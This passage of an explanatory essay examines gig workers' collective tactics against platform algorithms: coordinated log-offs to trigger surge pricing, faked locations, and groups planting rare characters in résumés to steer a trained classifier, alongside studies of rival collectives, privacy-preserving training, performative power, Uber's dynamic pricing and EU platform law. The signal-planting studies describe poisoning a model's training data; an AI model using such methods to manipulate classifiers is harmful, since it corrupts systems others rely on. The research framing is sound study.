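| Changed data that software learns from or searches | 3 | Fan-fiction writers posting odd stories, a browser extension that clicks on adverts at random |
| Avoided the software | 3 | Moving Upwork jobs off the site, asking customers to delete Instacart |

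The seven cases in the second row could count as exploiting a rule or as involving training data, because a ranking may follow a fixed formula or a model that learns from the same activity. So between three and ten cases involved training data, and at least eight exploited a rule. None of the three clear training-data cases involves gig workers. Sigg and colleagues describe one of them, a scheme to confuse facial recognition with ambiguous photos, as only theoretical so far.

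The list can't show how common each tactic is. Drivers who log off together leave traces in prices and on forums, but a few hundred people who put odd dashes in their résumés might never be reported. The list also records what groups tried without showing how much they gained.

Sigg and colleagues argue that a group has less influence over a fixed rule than over a learned model. The figures for surge pricing and résumés fit this. In the model of Reagan National Airport, the surge began only after 40 of the 160 drivers (25%) had logged off, whereas the résumé group needed less than 0.5% of the data. A surge formula counts every driver in the zone, so a group's influence depends on its share of the total. A classifier can learn a separate pattern for résumés with dashes, and the group is the majority among those.

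One person can exploit some fixed rules alone. For example, an Amazon driver could get more offers by putting a single phone in a tree. Rules that treat people one at a time are often easier to exploit than a model that pools everyone's data.

Rules also respond quickly. The drivers at Reagan could see within minutes whether a log-off had worked and try again the same evening. Members who plant a signal must wait for the platform to retrain, and may not know when that happens or whether their data is used. If nothing changes, they can't easily tell whether the signal was too common, the platform had removed it or the group was too small. For a driver who wants better pay tonight, a surge rule that takes 40 people to move may well be more useful than a model that only a few can move.

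### When members get the instructions wrong

The original theory assumes that every member changes their data exactly as agreed. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. Some used the wrong character or put it in arbitrary places, and in some tests they also gave the wrong label.

Mistakes in the text alone did little harm once 0.5% of people took part. When the mistakes also affected the labels, success at that size fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group of 0.25% with one member in ten making mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% with four in ten making them.

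The larger group wasn't short of careful members. In a training set of 25,000 résumés, it would have about 75 correct ones and the smaller group about 56. The difference is that the larger group also had 50 faulty résumés and the smaller one only six, so the faulty résumés must have done active harm. Karan and colleagues extend the theorem to cover this. If hardly any ordinary records contain the signal and the classifier is ideal, the guarantee becomes roughly

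1 − (α₂/α₁) × overlap × gap,

where α₁ is the share of people who follow the instructions and α₂ the share who get them wrong. The overlap is how often the faulty records still contain the intended signal, and the gap is how far the wanted label trails the most common one in those records. Suppose the overlap is one half and the gap is at its maximum of one. The guarantee is then 67% for the larger group and 94% for the smaller one.

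Large real-world groups have many chances to make such mistakes. Karan and colleagues cite *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), by Xiao, Zheng and others, which examines how millions of music fans organise to influence online platforms. Some fans act as organisers and teach the others how to use a platform to get the result they want. Members can easily misread the instructions, because they are detailed and the available actions vary by device. The study is good evidence that very large groups can coordinate. It also suggests that an organiser with limited time may do better to check that existing members have understood than to recruit new ones.

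Mistakes matter less for some tactics than for others. A courier who misremembers the #DeclineNow minimum as $6 still pushes pay up, though not as far. But a freelancer who attaches the agreed signal to the wrong skill works against the rest of the group.

### Rival groups

Several groups may try to influence the same model without knowing about each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested this with two groups that planted characters in the same résumé data. In the worst cases, groups that succeeded almost every time alone succeeded only about a quarter of the time when both acted.

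Two groups could interfere with each other even when they had chosen different characters and wanted different labels. In one pair of groups, the software that splits text into units for the language model treated two rare characters as the same. The model therefore received a single signal with two conflicting labels, and one group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With two more familiar characters the problem didn't arise, and at low participation the second group even helped the first. A group that follows the theorem and picks the rarest possible signal may therefore end up sharing it with another group.

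Karan and colleagues also tested groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to influence a recommender system. Two groups promoting different films helped each other slightly, while a group promoting films and a group demoting others interfered with each other. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Suppose four groups each have 1% of the population. If all four tie the same signal to the same label, they have the strength of one group with 4%. If they use unrelated signals, each has only the strength of its own 1%. If they tie the same signal to four different labels, none has any guarantee of success.

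In simulations where four groups together controlled 40% of the data, the average guarantee was 97% when groups of similar size agreed on a label, and close to zero when they disagreed. Battiloro and colleagues also checked their guarantees against classifiers they trained on simulated data and US Census records. In 120 comparisons, a group did worse than its guarantee only twice, but in about three cases out of ten the guarantee was so low that no result could fall below it.

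The theory assumes that members are typical of the whole population until they change their data. That seems unlikely for gig workers, since people who join a campaign about low pay probably already refuse more jobs than other workers do. Battiloro and colleagues show that weaker guarantees still hold if members differ somewhat from everyone else.

Lewandowska's *Workers vs. the Algorithm* (2025) simulates gig work. Simulations like this and the one of #DeclineNow can show what workers could achieve under a given set of rules, but few outsiders can tell whether a platform actually uses those rules.

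### Training that protects privacy

A platform can also weaken these groups unintentionally by using differential privacy, which means training a model so that one person's record has little effect on the result. The usual method limits how far any single record can move the model at each training step, then adds random noise. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) study how this affects a group that plants a signal. The limit reduces how far each member can push the model, and the noise blurs the direction in which they are all pushing.

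In one illustration, a group of 10% shifts the boundary between two labels under ordinary training but not under private training. Proven lower bounds on a group's success depend on its size and the strength of the privacy protection. In experiments on several datasets, private training also reduced a group's influence.

Differentially private training limits a coordinated group's influence on a model but doesn't remove it, because the protection applies to one record at a time. Suppose that changing one person's record can make any particular trained model at most 1.1 times as likely. Changing 100 records can then make it up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ (almost 14,000) times as likely. Solanki and colleagues also find that groups can still succeed under stricter privacy. But a platform that adopted this kind of training to protect its couriers' records would also make it harder for those couriers to change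 the model together.

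## How far platforms can steer workers

Workers who want to change a platform's model have to recruit other workers and agree on a plan, whereas the platform can change the behaviour of all its workers at once by editing a rule. How far it can push them depends on what else they could do with their time and whether it can set a different rule for each worker.

### Learning and steering

A platform that forecasts its drivers' hours can reduce its errors in two ways. It can fit their current behaviour better, for example by adding school holidays to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this learning. Or it can pay drivers extra to keep regular hours, which makes their hours easier to predict. This is steering, which means changing behaviour so that the objective is easier to meet.

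Performative risk, a model's average loss on the data its own use produces, splits into the same two parts. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement, and write R(φ, θ) for the average loss of θ on data produced under φ. Then

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term on the right is the learning part, which the platform can calculate from data it already has. The part in brackets is steering, the change in loss that comes from people reacting to the new model. The equation is true by definition, since it only adds and subtracts the same term.

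In the earlier example of partly self-fulfilling predictions about couriers, the two parts have opposite effects on the error. On data collected while the stable model was in use, the optimal model has a squared error of 0.2361, compared with 0.2344 for the stable model. But using the optimal model widens the gap between experienced and new couriers, which lowers its error by 0.0028, to 0.2333. A platform that compared the models only on past data would therefore reject the better one.

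### Performative power, measured in hours

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much steering a company can do. Performative power is the largest average change a platform can cause in its participants by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here f is a change the platform could make, "sup" means the largest value over all such changes, and the sum runs over the n participants. Participant u's data is z(u) now and would be z_f(u) after the change, and dist is the distance between the two. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel, so if one driver works five hours more and another five hours less, the average change is five hours even though the total hours worked stay the same.

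Suppose four drivers work 12, 32, 36 and 44 hours a week, and the platform can offer a $100 weekly bonus for reaching a set number of hours. Each driver wants at least $10 on top of ordinary pay for every extra hour, so nobody will add more than ten hours to get the bonus. If the platform must set the same threshold for everybody, 42 hours adds the most work. The second driver adds ten hours, the third adds six and the other two change nothing, an average of four. If the platform can instead set each driver's threshold ten hours above their usual total, all four add ten.

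Now suppose a rival app pays drivers $50 a week to turn this bonus down. The bonus is then worth only $50 more than the alternative, so nobody will add more than five hours for it.

| What the rival app pays | Power with one threshold for all | Power with personal thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| $50 | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
| $100 | 0 | 0 |

Hardt and colleagues prove the general versions of both effects for strategic classification. An outside option lowers the most that a person will spend on pleasing the platform. Full personalisation lets the platform get that maximum from everyone, because it no longer has to pick one threshold that suits some people and misses the rest. They also show that

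P ≤ 2LΔγ,

where Δγ is how much more the platform's reward is worth than the outside option, and L is the furthest a person can move per dollar of effort. In the example without a rival, L is 0.1 hours and Δγ is $100, so the limit is 20 hours. It is twice the ten hours above because an existing rule might already have drawn drivers ten hours one way, and a new rule could draw them ten hours the other way.

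A company's performative power, P, also limits how much it can gain from steering. If the company fits its model to past data and ignores people's reactions, its loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most a fixed multiple of P. A company with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a company to a price taker, a firm too small to affect the market price.

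In the simplest model, competition between just two companies with identical services reduces each one's power to zero, because workers leave whichever company asks for more effort. Ride-hailing is far from this model because a driver's rating on one app doesn't count on another, and a second app is a poor alternative if it already has more drivers than jobs, as Lyft did during Uber's lockouts in New York.

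Performative power is a causal measure, so estimating it for Uber would require knowing what drivers would have done if the company had not made a given change. The effect of any one change gives a lower bound, because performative power is the largest effect that any possible change could have. A large study of Uber's pay shows that even this bound is hard to estimate from outside the company.

### Uber's pay before and after dynamic pricing

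Uber's British drivers used to get a fixed share of a fare based on time and distance, with Uber keeping 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip. They depend on place, time, the chance that either side cancels, and factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

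*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared pay before and after the change. It used Uber's own records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from 258 UK drivers, who contributed them through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their data. A group of 15 drivers helped to choose the questions.

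Drivers' hourly earnings depend on what counts as work. Uber counts the time spent driving to a pick-up and carrying a passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
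| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's income per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs. Pay per logged-in hour, which includes waiting, fell by 14%, while pay per hour on jobs fell by 3%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the rough share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs, which dropped from about 60% to 53%. Most of the fall in pay per logged-in hour therefore came from drivers spending more of their time waiting.

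Uber's mean share of each fare stayed at 25% while its income per hour rose by 38%, because it took a larger share of expensive trips. If it keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, for example, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Some of the 38% rise may be inflation, because it compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, and Binns and colleagues mention an inflation adjustment only for pay.

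Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and the other 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a bigger drop than in the whole sample, but that doesn't match the figures above, perhaps because they adjusted only one set for inflation. Drivers whose pay didn't fall had accepted slightly more of their offers than the rest.

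The researchers also tested whether past experience still helped to predict a trip's pay, by training a statistical model on more than 60 facts about each trip. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 data did far worse in 2023 than guessing the average every time. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' knowledge much less useful. But a model trained on 2017 data still explained 79% of the variation in 2023, and one trained on 2019 data explained 83% in 2024, so the old patterns can't have disappeared entirely. Also, for a year from February 2022, a field in Uber's records that had held the passenger's fare held something else, which may have made some of the predictions less accurate.

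### What the study can't separate

Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. This matters most for waiting, which drivers in the study blamed on a recruitment drive. One spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". If those drivers would have joined anyway, waits would have grown under the old pricing too. The evidence on Uber's share is stronger, since a fixed commission can't vary between trips, but a year of fare data is missing, so the "before" figure is at least a year old.

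The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. Drivers who ask a campaigning organisation to retrieve their data may be more likely than others to have had trouble with Uber.

Uber had already responded to press reports that it sometimes took almost half of a fare. A spokesman said that such shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The mean share of 25% supports this, but averaging over trips hides the fact that Uber takes a larger share of expensive ones. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average, but it calculates its share differently from Binns and colleagues. If a passenger uses a £5 discount on a £20 trip, and so pays £15, and the driver gets £14, Binns and colleagues put Uber's cut at £6, while Uber puts it at £1. Both figures are meaningful, but only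 the first compares Uber's own valuation of the trip with the driver's pay.

### Whether there is still a shared price

The drivers who wanted to "stay logged off until 2.5x" could all see the same multiplier. Under dynamic pricing, a driver who gets a £14 offer learns little about what anyone else would get for a different trip. Logging off together might still raise pay, because offers can depend on how many drivers are available. But the drivers would find it harder to tell whether it had worked and when to log back on.

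Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences". The pay study suggests that pay for a given trip did not yet depend much on the driver. In 2024, facts about the trips explained 89% of the variation in pay, which leaves at most 11% for differences in how Uber treats drivers and everything else the model missed. That remainder could still be noticeable. If pay typically varied by £9 around its average, the unexplained part would typically be about £3.

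Drivers might be able to recover a shared price by pooling their trip records. A model trained on pooled trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 almost as well as one trained on trips from 2024. An organisation with enough drivers' records could therefore tell members what a trip usually pays, and members could agree to refuse anything well below that.

Targeted offers would be a bigger problem for such a campaign than targeted prices. The #DeclineNow rule works without a shared price, because each courier applies the $7 minimum to their own offers. But it needs low offers to reach couriers who will refuse them. If 27 of 30 idle couriers belong to the campaign and the platform can predict who will accept $4, it can send every low offer to the other three while they are free, and members get no chance to push the price up by declining.

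### Fraud or bargaining

Platforms treat much of this behaviour as fraud that harms riders and other workers. The best evidence for their view comes from faked locations. Drivers who put phones in trees took jobs from honest drivers without raising the pay for a delivery, and passengers wait longer when a driver fakes a location to jump the queue.

Log-offs cost riders money more directly. At about 40 rides per surge, the $10 surges at Reagan National Airport would have cost riders up to $400 in total each time. In the simulation of the airport, some riders gave up, and late at night some real riders may have had no other way home. Riders had no part in the drivers' dispute with Uber, and the app did not show them that the shortage was artificial.

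Supporters of the drivers see the same behaviour as a way for people with few other means to bargain. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's software unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work by reducing their access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. Couriers who bargained in the conventional way, by striking openly, could therefore lose future work automatically. One driver in the UK pay study said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

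There is also evidence that some platform workers are in serious need. Simet and Bacciarelli, who draw on Human Rights Watch's research and argue for stronger protection, cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux. The workers earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the minimum wage. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one.

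Low pay explains why workers try these tactics, but it doesn't undo the deception or the harm to other drivers. The two views are compatible if each tactic is judged separately. Refusing a low offer is the easiest to defend, because the courier is being honest with the platform and DoorDash's own rules allow it. Faking a location is the hardest, because it deceives the platform and mostly moves income from one worker to another. A group log-off falls in between. The drivers really are offline, but they intend to work as soon as the price rises, and much of the extra money comes from riders. It resembles a very short strike without a public demand. The companies' case against it is weaker because Uber and Lyft restricted supply themselves in New York.

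### Losing the account

A platform's strongest response is to deactivate a worker's account, temporarily or permanently. In strategic classification terms, the threat raises the cost of gaming. Suppose a log-off brings a driver an extra $10, and losing the account would cost $3,000 in income. A 1% chance of deactivation then costs $30 on average, so a driver who takes part loses $20 on average.

The threat of deactivation works only if honest drivers are less likely to be deactivated. If they face a 0.8% chance of losing the account anyway, taking part in the log-off adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of $6, and the log-off is profitable again. Mistakes seem to be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that software had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers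 surveyed, were later cleared. The survey is self-reported, but false accusations at close to this rate would make the punishment unfair and less effective.

Fear of deactivation also changes behaviour unrelated to gaming the algorithms. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A platform that looked only at its data would see a high acceptance rate and could miss that drivers felt unsafe.

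In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The regulator found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or given them adequate human review.

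Uber is appealing the fine. It told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that its process now includes human reviews and a chance to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The fine is therefore evidence about how Uber treated drivers up to 2022, not about its current practice.

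### Contractors who agree on a price

Competition law generally forbids independent businesses to agree on prices, whereas employees may bargain together over pay. A worker's legal status can therefore determine whether a campaign like #DeclineNow counts as union activity or as a cartel. Classifying drivers as contractors lets companies avoid the duties of an employer and makes it riskier for the drivers to act together.

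US antitrust law has an exemption for labour, but how far it covers independent contractors is unsettled. In the EU, the European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow self-employed people who work alone through a platform to negotiate collective agreements with it. Talks between a drivers' association and Uber fit under those guidelines much more easily than a log-off that raises the fare without any negotiation.

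Some courts have avoided the problem by ruling that the workers had been employees. Spain's Supreme Court did so in 2020 for couriers at the delivery company Glovo, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive, covers workers whose platforms direct and control their work. Where the facts show such control, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also cover people who really are self-employed.

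Platforms must tell workers which data and main parameters their automated systems use, the relative importance of each parameter, and how a worker's behaviour affects decisions. DoorDash's list of matching factors would probably fall short because it gives no weights. The duty brings workers' situation closer to strategic classification, in which people know the rule, although workers still wouldn't have the formula. They may then game the rule more, as participants in Kenya did after disclosure, but they will also waste less effort on things that don't count.

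Platforms must also inform workers before making changes that affect working conditions. A pay change like Uber's quick cap on the surge at Reagan would require notice, but the directive sets no minimum period, so the notice could be short. Platforms must consult workers' representatives on substantial changes, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives.

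Several of the rules make it easier for workers to organise:

- Platforms must provide a way for workers to contact each other privately, and may not read the messages.
- They may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action. A model that picked out likely participants in a strike would be illegal.
- Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them. If rival platforms accept these, the outside option becomes more valuable and performative power falls.

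A private channel could reach the couriers who work in the same town, which #DeclineNow never did. Not every plan they agree on there would be legal.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must reverse it or pay compensation. People who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, who may include some self-employed drivers, are still entitled to a human decision but not to reasons or review.

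All of this depends on national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which the Hungarian news site 444 lists with those three among the topics of its report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). France was still drafting its law, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but until those governments pass their laws, most of the EU's platform workers can't count on the new rights, though they already have the data protection rights behind the Dutch fine and the British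 pay study.
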